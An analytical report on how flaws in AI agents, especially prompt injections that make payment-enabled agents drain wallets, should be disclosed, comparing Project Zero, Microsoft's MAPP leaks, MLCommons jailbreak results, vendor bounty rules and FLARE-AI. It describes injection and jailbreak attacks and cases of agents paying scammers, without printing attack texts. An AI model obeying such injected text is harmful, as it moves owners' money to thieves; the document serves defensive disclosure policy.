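Even 12% probably understates what maintainers can do. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in the eight weeks before November, so many of the reports may have been only weeks old. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of them without an outside check, and some describe flaws that don't exist, which maintainers must spend time reading about but can't fix. Of 34 reports that curl had published, its maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine.

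The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck also takes these as evidence of rediscovery, with other people finding and fixing the flaws first, but under Anthropic's definition they don't show that any outsider found anything. They do suggest that repeated searches with similar models tend to find the same flaws, which gives Stanley's worry some indirect support.

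Until Anthropic has told the maintainer, an entry in the ledger contains only a date and a hash of the finding, which lets anyone verify later that Anthropic didn't change the details. The project's name appears only when the embargo ends. This makes Anthropic accountable for its dates, but a company that uses the affected software can't act on a hash. Project Zero's early notices are more useful to such a company because they name the product.

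Software closer to agents with wallets has the same backlog. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Vendors had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or Alt Security may have published those flaws because fixes were ready.

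### A deadline for prompt injection

Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a disclosure deadline counted from the date of the report, as Project Zero's now is, at least gives both sides a date. Silvanovich writes that the team often had to negotiate over whether a flaw was really fixed, especially in code that outsiders can't inspect. She expects more such disputes as vendors use measures other than patches. It would be very hard to settle whether a flaw was fixed in a hosted agent whose developer had retrained the model and adjusted a filter.

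The vendor can still add an authorization check or a confirmation step before the ninety-day deadline, so a private report can ask for one of these. If the toolkit's code is public, the discoverer can verify that the vendor has made the change.

If the vendor has done nothing by the deadline, Project Zero's usual defence of publication applies only in part. The team argues that a patch normally arrives soon after a missed deadline, and that turning one of its reports into a practical attack takes substantial further work. Neither is true of an attack text that already works against a model, so the discoverer can still publish on the deadline, naming the product and the missing control but withholding the text.

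When a vendor refused to fix a flaw, Project Zero published the technical details immediately, reasoning that a bug the vendor doesn't regard as a security problem needs no secrecy. With prompt injection, a vendor may refuse because it can't fix the model, even though the possible loss is large. That refusal justifies warning the agents' owners immediately, but not publishing the text of the injection.

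Someone who learns that Windows has an unspecified flaw can do little until Microsoft releases a patch, but an agent's owner can lower its spending cap right away. Arora, Telang and Xu extended their model to users who can protect themselves without a patch, and found that the best deadline is then shorter. They also found that this ability can raise the total cost, because users who can't protect themselves may end up worse off. For agents, those users would be owners whose service offers no cap and owners who never see the notice.

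## Telling some defenders first: Microsoft's early-warning programme and staged release

A vendor with a patch nearly ready can tell a few security companies about the flaw before it tells everyone else. Those companies write detection logic in advance, so their customers have some protection on the day the patch comes out, even if they take weeks to install it. Microsoft has done this since 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). It has traced one leak to a member, and outsiders have suspected two more.

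### What members receive, and how early

Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday each month. When Microsoft (2008) announced MAPP, exploit code based on the patches was sometimes appearing within hours of their release. Security companies wrote their signatures by studying the same patches, so they started no earlier than the attackers.

Microsoft admits companies that sell products which block attacks on its customers. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, write their own protections and tell Microsoft about any duty to report flaws to third parties. They may not sell attack tools. In return they get technical details of the flaws, malicious web addresses, file hashes and occasionally proof-of-concept code, which triggers a flaw so that a member can test its rule. How early the details arrive depends on the tier:

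| Tier | Details arrive | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours before the patch | Companies whose governments require them to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours before | Companies with no such duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days before | Experienced members that share data on attacks |
| Validate | No published time | Invited members that test Microsoft's guidance |

Members report to Microsoft 10 days after each release, and again after 30 days with a list of the flaws they protected against and data on how those protections performed. Microsoft can expel members that do too little. The 30-day reports should show how many attacks the early details helped to stop, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the programme's benefits outweigh the harm from its leaks.

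The possible benefit is large. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, a November 2026 post promoting the company's security software, reports that 38% of critical exposures from the monthly releases remain unpatched after five days. A good rule in a member's product could protect affected machines until they are patched.

### The leak of March 2012

In May 2011 the Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. He sold it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to vendors, and the initiative told Microsoft about it in August. Microsoft released the patch on 13 March 2012. Two days later, code that could crash an unpatched machine was public.

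Suspicion fell first on the Zero Day Initiative, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft slams Windows exploit code disclosure*. Auriemma defended the Initiative by pointing out that the leaked program dated from November 2011 and contained a label referring to Microsoft's security team. The code had therefore probably come from Microsoft or someone Microsoft had given it to. In *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, Wee (2012) confirmed on Microsoft's behalf that the code appeared to match what MAPP members had received.

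On 3 May Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, as the source of the leak and expelled it for breaking the non-disclosure agreement. Burt (2012), in *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*, reports this finding but does not explain how Microsoft reached it or say whether the company leaked the code on purpose. Burt also writes that the code came out before the patch, which conflicts with the dates in Microsoft's post.

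The leak did less harm because users could already install the patch. Microsoft also knew of no public code that did more than crash a machine. Still, the leak saved attackers some work, and people were soon offering a $1,500 bounty for a version that worked in Metasploit, a popular toolkit for testing attacks.

The label in the program helped people work out where it had come from. A vendor can also give each member a slightly different copy, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the member who leaked it. This would work less well for a prompt injection, because a leaker could remove whatever made the copy unique by rewording the text.

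### Suspicions after the SharePoint attacks

In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations around the world by exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers the organisations ran themselves. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the flaws and the attacks. The company blamed three groups based in China for at least some of the attacks, and Beijing denied involvement.

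Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and it first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July, the day before the patch. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that this timing led some experts to think a leak by a rogue member was the most likely explanation.

The dates also suggest which members could have leaked the details. The second and third notices came five days and one day before the patch, matching the lead times of the ANS and Entry+ tiers, and the first notice probably went to a smaller invited group. Companies that first heard on 7 July had only hours to pass the details on before the first attempts, so any leak more likely came from a member that knew by 3 July.

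Someone may also have found the flaws independently, or learned of them from a person outside the programme. Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025) mentions that the July patch did not fully fix one flaw. The incomplete fix may help explain the large wave of attacks later that month, but it can't explain attempts made before the patch existed.

Microsoft investigated, and in July it stopped giving some members proof-of-concept code. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the change applies to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, which would include China. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that the programme has about a dozen Chinese members and that they would get a general description at the same time as the patch,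 though Microsoft's current rules give them six hours' notice.

Microsoft would not tell Satter the status of the investigation, and it does not appear to have published a result since. The restriction is weak evidence of a leak, because a cautious company might have imposed it on suspicion alone. An earlier investigation is also weak evidence. Microsoft looked into at least two Chinese members after the 2021 attacks on its Exchange email servers, according to Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak*, but it seems to have published no finding in that case either.

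Excluding a whole country's companies harms their customers. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), Mei Danowski, who writes a newsletter on Chinese cybersecurity, calls the choice of two long-established companies, VenusTech and NSFOCUS, reasonable if they aren't on a sanctions list. Other Chinese companies take part in offensive hacking as well as defence. A rule based on a reporting law treats both kinds alike, but Microsoft can apply it without proving anything about a particular member.

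### How large the circle should be

Suppose each of n members has the same chance q of leaking something in a given year, and that they leak independently. The chance of at least one leak that year is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 0.2%, a group of 10 has a 2% chance of a leak in a year, and a group of 81 has a 15% chance. MAPP had 81 members in 2021. If both suspicions were correct, it had three leaks in 18 years, which gives a rate of roughly 0.2%. If only the 2012 leak was real, the rate is about a third of that. Any unnoticed leaks would make the rate higher.

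Each new member adds about as much risk as the last but usually protects fewer additional customers, because a few large companies already cover most of the market. This is a reason to keep the group small, but the customers of a small security company may have no other protection.

The lower tiers let Microsoft keep members it trusts less by giving them limited access. A member that gets the details six hours before the patch can give an attacker at most a six-hour head start, compared with five days for a member that gets them five days early. Withholding the proof-of-concept code also makes a leak less useful to attackers.

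Another advantage of MAPP is that members have to keep the details secret only briefly, because a Microsoft patch arrives within days. A prompt-injection detector may stay in use for years without a patch to replace it. In the example, a circle of 81 with a 15% chance of a leak each year has about a 56% chance of at least one leak in five years. An early-warning programme for agents would therefore suit short-lived information, such as a thief's wallet address or an attack on a toolkit whose fix is due next week, better than detection logic that has to stay secret indefinitely.

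### Staged release in AI research

AI researchers now share attack materials with similarly limited groups. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models with downloadable weights resist known jailbreaks. The test comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds shared AI benchmarks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one. The test covers harmful text and excludes agents that use tools, so its scores don't apply to payments, but its release policy could.

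MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade and how much its safety drops under attack. It also publishes the scoring rules, the automated graders' error rates, and results for each kind of harm and each category of attack, averaged over all eight models. It withholds the names of the specific attacks, the prompts, the code and each model's results by category. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see this evidence under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks.

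Maple and colleagues judged every item by the worst harm that could realistically follow, because published results "cannot be recalled". For weapons of mass destruction, that harm is catastrophic. For a payment attack, it would be the total thieves could take from every exposed wallet, so the same test would restrict publication more for an attack on a popular toolkit without payment limits than for an attack on one that caps payments by default.

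The policy is also meant to stop developers from training their models on the test. This seems the stronger reason for secrecy here, because MLCommons took its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, where a determined attacker could find many of them.

A third reason for withholding each model's results by category is that they lack a margin of error. Maple and colleagues decided that results this sensitive should have one, which their graders can't yet provide. Zscaler named four models that paid a scammer but didn't give the number of runs, so its results would not have met this standard. Withholding the results means that someone choosing a model can see which has the better overall grade, but not which is weak against a particular category of attack.

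In November, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) used a different order of release for the attack on deployed agents in *Voluntary Servitude*. Before releasing anything, they notified the providers of all six models they had tested and the vendors of four browser agents and two detectors. Each notice included a defence and started a 90-day embargo, which they extend if a fix is under way.

The paper gives the defence in full, so developers outside that group can use it immediately. It also describes the attack and includes shortened examples. The embargo covers only the complete templates and the full set of attack texts, which most other defenders don't need. After it ends, the researchers will release these materials only on request and for research use.

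Publishing the defence also shows it to attackers. In tests against attackers who hadn't adapted to it, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. Zendel and colleagues left open how well it would hold up against attackers who had. Early publication still seems right, because the defence is an instruction that each developer has to add to an agent, and they need to see it to do that.

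The request process is harder to assess because the researchers don't explain how they will check who is asking. A single dishonest recipient could repost all the texts. The process does at least leave a list of people who received them, and it keeps out anyone unwilling to ask.

### Developers outside the circle

Someone who builds a shopping agent with a free toolkit would not qualify for any of these groups. MAPP requires a commercial security product that blocks attacks rather than only detecting them. Microsoft's separate scheme for incident responders doesn't include the early details. Zendel and colleagues followed normal practice by notifying the companies whose products they had tested, but a developer who builds on one of those companies' models would have had to wait for the paper.

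Users of free detectors expect to see the detection rules, so even if Microsoft admitted the developers to its programme, they couldn't publish a new rule before the patch without revealing the flaw.

Admitting every small developer wouldn't work either. Anyone can download a toolkit such as AgentKit without giving a name, so its maker may not know whom to tell. A list of several thousand recipients would also probably soon leak. If each of 2,000 recipients had a 0.2% chance of leaking the warning within a year, the chance of at least one leak in that time would be 98%. The private warning would soon become public, and some of these developers would hear of it late.

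They need less detail than a company writing a detector, since a notice that names the toolkit and the missing control is enough for them to limit payments. A vendor can publish that notice for everyone while sending the details to a small group. The most useful members of that group would be wallet providers and payment processors, because each can block a thief's account for many agents at once, including agents whose developers have never heard of the attack.

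### Europe's duty to tell the authorities

Staged release is normally voluntary, but the European Union now requires one form of it. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software, has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. Most of its other requirements begin in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

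The manufacturer sends the report to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform that opened the same day. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an official guide to the reporting rules, gives three deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available

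Severe security incidents also require a report, with a month for the final one.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers send their reports to authorities, although Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, tells them that they must publish a report. The national team that receives a report normally shares it with its counterparts in other affected countries, but it may delay doing so under conditions that the European Commission set out in a separate regulation, as ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about the vulnerability and any steps they can take, which could help an agent's owner more than the official report does.

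The duty applies only when there is "reliable evidence" of abuse by a malicious actor, a phrase Brombach quotes from the Act. x402warden's test transfers would not have counted, because no thief was involved. Nor would the payments by Zscaler's test agent. The theft of the DRB tokens would have met this condition, but it happened four months before the duty took effect, and the Act might not have applied to Bankr anyway. The Act covers "products with digital elements", which Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* lists as software, hardware and remote data processing. Remote data processing refers to online functions that a product needs to work, so a service that people use only by posting on X may fall outside the law, while an installed wallet app would probably fall within it.

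A wallet toolkit is software, so a company that sells one in the EU must report attacks on it. The duty is less clear for a free, open-source toolkit. If a company gives the code away to attract customers to its paid wallet service, regulators could reasonably treat the release as commercial and the company as a manufacturer. A foundation that maintains the code without selling anything is more likely to be an "open-source software steward", a category with lighter duties. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says that stewards will use the platform "once applicable", which implies that their duty to report hasn't started. AgentKit looks more like a commercial release, because Coinbase also sells wallet services to developers, but no regulator appears to have ruled on such a toolkit.

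A developer who builds an agent with the toolkit and sells it in the EU is its manufacturer, however small the business, and has the same 24-hour deadline. Many may not know this, as Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. Greenbone sells security software and benefits from alarm about the Act, but it didn't conduct the survey.

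These reports add to the people who could leak details of a flaw, since several governments may receive them before a fix exists. Microsoft's lowest tier reflects a similar concern. The European duty shouldn't put a European security company in that tier, however, because it covers only flaws in a manufacturer's own products that attackers already use. A company that hears from Microsoft about an unexploited flaw in Windows has nothing to report under this duty.

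## How AI companies receive reports: 264 vendor policies and FLARE-AI

The European reporting duty begins only once somebody has attacked a product. Someone who finds a weakness before anyone exploits it has to take it to the company, and depends on the company to have a channel for such reports, treat the weakness as a security problem and allow publication later. Longpre and colleagues note that the Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to adopt a coordinated disclosure process. Most of the Act's requirements don't apply until December 2027, so for now AI companies largely make their own rules.

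### What the policies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% pay for valid reports, 16% accept reports without paying, and 8% give only a contact address.

The three University of Edinburgh researchers took their sample from the product lists of Gartner, a market research company. The lists cover nine kinds of AI product, including models, generative AI applications and data science platforms. For each vendor, the researchers searched the main bounty platforms, the standard file in which many websites publish a security contact, and the wider web. Any channel they missed would probably be hard for others to find too.

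They collected 168 documents and found that 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI risks or products in their policies. They split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted these by theme. To test the method, two researchers sorted the same 100 passages separately. Their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Piao then sorted the rest.

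Vendors listed some common kinds of flaw as in or out of scope this often:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond what a user may do | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
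| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection is ten mentions out of 14. So at most ten of the 264 vendors, about 4%, state in writing that they accept prompt-injection reports, and nearly all the others don't state whether they do.

Vendors readily accept reports of flaws they define by the result, such as an action the user never authorised, but are less willing to accept those they define by the method. This supports Thacker's advice to name a report after the unauthorised action.

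Vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws also suggest how to word a report. Eight vendors exclude flaws with no demonstrable security impact, seven exclude behaviour they expect from a model, and five exclude results that a researcher can't reproduce reliably. A report can show security impact by describing the emptied wallet. The injection may work only some of the time, but the report can also point out that the agent has no payment cap, which a researcher can show consistently and the vendor can fix by adding one.

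### Three kinds of vendor

Piao and colleagues sort the 264 vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive** (46 vendors). Nine of these encourage AI reports and explain what they want, 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent** (115 vendors). These have a policy or a contact address but don't mention AI flaws.
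- **Restrictive** (103 vendors). Seven of these refuse AI reports, and the other 96 have no reporting channel.

The last label is misleading, because 93% of the "restrictive" vendors have simply published no way to report anything. Many may be young companies that haven't got round to it. A start-up like that might welcome an email about its agent's wallet, whereas Tripadvisor has explicitly excluded attacks on its AI systems. (The proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, although Piao and colleagues count only 48 vendors that mention AI, so the groups are approximate.)

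A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports about them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has such a policy, yet it has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Another 49 vendors with such policies use bounty platforms whose forms include AI categories, so a researcher can submit a report but won't know whether the vendor will accept it.

Policies that mention AI are generally more complete. About 65% of them commit to a timetable for responding, compared with 31% of the rest. The gap is much smaller for disclosure rules, which appear in 56% of the policies that mention AI and 50% of the others. Researchers therefore often can't tell from a vendor's policy when they may publish.

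The study has two limitations for readers concerned with payments. Gartner's lists cover types of AI products, so readers can learn little from the results about wallet providers or payment toolkits. The data also end in August 2025, before two of the largest model makers changed their rules.

### Current rules on injections that move money

OpenAI was one of the eight vendors that sent AI reports to a separate channel. It had argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bounty programme because nobody can fix them directly. In March 2026, it opened a public safety bounty that accepts prompt injection by third parties (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, the attacker's text must make a victim's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. An unwanted payment would seem to count as a harmful action. Jailbreaks remain out of scope.

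The 50% threshold helps engineers reproduce an attack and test a fix, but it is a poor measure of the risk of theft. An attack that works one time in ten falls far short of the threshold, yet a thief who tries it on ten agents has a 65% chance of getting at least one payment. OpenAI says it may consider other reports that show a direct path to harm and a specific remedy, so a researcher with a less reliable attack should include a proposed payment limit.

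The programme pays up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn the maximum, a researcher must show a severe problem that recurs consistently and recommend clear steps to address it. DIGIT, a technology news site, found that the first two rewards averaged $500. The thief who robbed the Grok-linked wallet took far more, so a bounty this size won't tempt many thieves to report a flaw instead of exploiting it, though it might persuade an honest researcher to spend a week on the problem.

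Google's AI bounty, which began in October 2025, pays more. SecurityWeek reports that it offers up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the definition of this top category requires "a clear security impact". A purchase that the user never requested would probably qualify. Google takes reports about harmful content through other channels.

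Google explained its reasoning about such problems most clearly in an earlier set of rules, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. It distinguished a vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is "often inherent to product features". The company may have good reason to keep such a feature but should add protections against large-scale misuse. An agent's ability to pay fits this description well, with a spending cap as the protection.

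Anthropic's position is harder to predict. Its bounty rules cover flaws in its infrastructure and code but exclude jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes, which researchers can report by email. An injection that makes an agent pay involves both the model's behaviour and the code that lets the payment through. Anthropic has paid for at least one report of an injection against an agent. The Next Web puts that reward at $100 and a similar one from GitHub at $500. These attacks could steal software developers' credentials, which may be worth far more to a thief than the rewards.

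The four companies whose products have come up most often compare as follows:

| Company | Injection that makes an agent pay | Reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In scope if it works at least half the time | Up to $7,500 | Not while a fix is under way |
| Google | Probably in scope, as a change to a victim's account | Up to $20,000 | Possible; the form asks about the reporter's plans |
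| Anthropic | Depends on whether the fault lies in code or in the model's behaviour | $100 in one comparable case | Under the policy that ended in May 2026, after agreeing the timing |
| Coinbase | Accepted in the AgentKit case | $2,000 in that case | With permission |

OpenAI's limit on publication covers vulnerability reports in general. OpenAI also promises to keep the report confidential, explaining that secrecy can protect users and systems during the repair. That is a good reason when the repair can be finished, but the repair of a prompt injection may never be.

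Each programme mainly covers the company's own products, but an agent with a wallet often combines products from several companies. The model maker may blame the toolkit for letting the payment through, while the toolkit maker may blame the developer for not setting a limit. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on another company's model forward reports to that company or tell researchers which company it is.

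### One form for several companies

FLARE-AI is meant to spare researchers this search. It is a free, open-source website where anyone can describe a flaw once and prepare a report for several organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that reporting the same flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more of filling in forms.

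The designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. Longpre and colleagues found that only three let people report anonymously. Nine offered a way to make the problem public, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only two, Google's and CERT/CC's, asked whether the reporter had already published or planned to, which a company needs to know to work out how much time it has.

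Between June and August 2025 the designers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers, 14 academics and four people from coordination bodies such as CERT/CC. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Researchers wanted a short form, because a long one would put people off, while the companies wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. The designers settled on up to 30 fields, six of them required, and the form shows only those relevant to the case.

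None of the 32 organisations was mainly a wallet provider or payment company. This matters because a wallet provider may be able to limit losses before a model maker can retrain its model.

### Following a report about a drained wallet

Suppose a researcher finds that text on a web page can make a shopping agent transfer out everything in its wallet. The agent combines one company's model, a second company's toolkit and a third company's wallet. The researcher has tested the attack only with worthless tokens and knows of no theft.

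FLARE-AI asks whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The researcher answers no to the first and yes to the second, so the form treats the case as a vulnerability. If a thief had already used the weakness, the first answer would also be yes, and the software would suggest sending the report to incident databases too. (Another early question screens out child sexual abuse material, which reporters must take to the proper authorities.)

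The researcher then names the model and describes the problem, the likely harm and any plans to publish. Other fields are for evidence and instructions for reproducing the attack. The software turns the answers into a standard file that other programs can read, and suggests a list of recipients. Selecting a model adds its maker to the list, and reporting a security vulnerability adds CERT/CC. The researcher can change the list before sending the report.

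Four recipients would be useful in this case:

- The model maker can train the model to resist this kind of text, and needs the working text to test the result.
- The toolkit maker can add a payment cap or a confirmation step, and needs to know where the code lets the payment through.
- The wallet provider can lower the default limit for every agent that uses its wallets. It needs little more than the toolkit's name and the missing control.
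- CERT/CC can look for the same weakness in other toolkits and try to agree on one publication date with all the companies.

Under the plan, developers would receive full technical details and incident databases would receive only public information, a form of staged release. In this case, the researcher might go further by leaving the working attack text out of the shared report and sending it separately to the model maker and the toolkit maker.

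Zhu and colleagues call the website a demo and say that, at launch, it automatically delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. The researcher in this example would probably have to contact at least the toolkit maker and the wallet provider directly.

The connection to CERT/CC is more advanced. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a link between FLARE-AI and VINCE, the system CERT/CC already uses for reports about ordinary software. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if disclosure seems warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also issue a public notice and a CVE number, which x402warden's AgentKit report apparently never received.

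CERT/CC could also reach payment companies missing from FLARE-AI, since its staff can contact a wallet provider that has never heard of FLARE-AI. But they may decide that a report isn't worth their time, and stolen money can move over a blockchain before they finish reviewing it. If a thief is already using the weakness, the researcher should contact the wallet provider directly before filling in any form.

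Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no copy of a report by default, and a reporter can produce the file without sending it to anyone. It also doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so a manufacturer with a 24-hour deadline under European law still has to file its own. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. Its first months should at least show how many companies agree to receive reports this way. Getting companies to agree is probably a bigger obstacle than the length of the forms.

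### Legal protection for researchers

A better form won't help researchers who are too afraid of legal action to use it. Some of FLARE-AI's designers co-wrote an earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which called for AI companies to accept reports of a broad range of flaws and to give researchers a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research that follows the company's rules. The paper also called for standard reports and a shared system for distributing them, which FLARE-AI tries to provide. FLARE-AI can't provide the safe harbour, because only the companies can make that promise.

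The test itself carries legal risk. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks its maker's usage policy. A safe harbour may not protect the tester, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer one. A successful test involving payments may also look like fraud in the company's records.

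Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. For example, in its former disclosure policy, which ended in May 2026, Anthropic promised not to pursue legal action over good-faith research, but kept the right to decide what counted as good faith. Researchers had to stay out of other people's accounts, exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it, and make no threats or demands for payment.

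These conditions are reasonable, but such a promise binds only the company that makes it. A test of the imagined shopping agent involves three companies, so the researcher would need a promise from each. The safest course is to use tokens with no market value, as x402warden did.

Anthropic's safe harbour covered researchers who followed its guidelines, which told them not to disclose a vulnerability until the company gave written notice. Anthropic added that it supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. But a researcher whose reports went unanswered, as Adversa's follow-ups to xAI did, might have had to stay silent or lose legal protection.

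A company has a fair reason to attach a condition like this, because without one a researcher could publish a working attack on the first day and still claim protection. A deadline would meet both concerns. For example, a policy could require silence for 90 days and then let the researcher publish without losing legal protection, whether or not the company had replied.

### Agreements not to publish

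Some programmes also require researchers to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks that help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids researchers to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after the company has fixed it.

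Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this keeps the public and governments from learning how often the safeguards fail or how long repairs take, and leaves it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Some capable researchers may refuse to sign and instead post their findings on social media, causing the exposure the agreement was meant to prevent.

The companies' best argument is that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could help someone cause serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but say the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They also suggest that some companies ignore reports because a written record could help people sue for negligence. That motive is plausible but hard to prove, and an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported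 a jailbreak to xAI and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic uses more open terms elsewhere. Its programme for jailbreaks that assist cyber attacks, set up for Claude Fable 5, requires no nondisclosure agreement. The programme pays nothing, but researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber abilities. The programme shows that a company can receive reports about dangerous abilities without permanently barring researchers from publishing them.

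These complaints are about jailbreaks, and the terms don't automatically apply to someone who reports a prompt injection that steals money. OpenAI's public safety bounty is separate from its private campaigns on biological risks. The case for permanent secrecy is also weaker for payment attacks, because an attack on a wallet becomes far less useful once the owner limits payments, while instructions for a weapon stay dangerous even after a company repairs its model.

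Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting companies keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Once the company fixes the problem or an agreed period passes, researchers could describe their findings in general terms. They could also tell governments and other affected companies. Under this proposal, a researcher reporting a payment injection could name the toolkit and the control it lacks.

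## Who gains from each kind of publication: the cases compared

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers publish a general description of an attack. Such a description may help owners more than thieves, or the reverse, depending on what each side already knows and can do with the information. Law professor Peter Swire, and later Oxford researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, worked out general ways to tell which side is likely to gain more.

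### What attackers and defenders each learn

Swire began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan from the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. In a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, he argued that each is right under different conditions. He asked how much a disclosure tells attackers that they would otherwise have missed, and how much it improves the defence. The answers give four cases:

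| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publication makes sense in the open-source case, and secrecy makes sense in the military case. In the information-sharing case, attackers and defenders both gain, so it matters more who receives the details. AgentKit's lack of a confirmation step was close to the open-source case, because thieves could find it in the public code and many owners probably hadn't looked. The text of a working injection against a hosted service is closer to the military case if no thief has attacked the service, because its users can do almost nothing with the exact words.

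*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the argument, compares two hidden defences. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but companions who see the fall will walk around it next time. A hidden camera can record one intruder after another without anyone noticing. Secrecy therefore lasts longer when attackers can't learn from their attempts or share what they learn. It offers little protection when thousands of people can probe the same software with almost no effort or expense.

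A thief notices when a detector refuses a payment, because no money arrives, but is less likely to notice a detector that quietly alerts a fraud team. Card companies can use quiet alerts because they can let a suspicious purchase go through and reverse it later. A blockchain transfer is final, so the detector has to refuse it in advance, and the thief learns that something gave the attempt away. Keeping the detection logic secret should therefore work for longer with cards than with wallets, even though wallet owners need the protection more.

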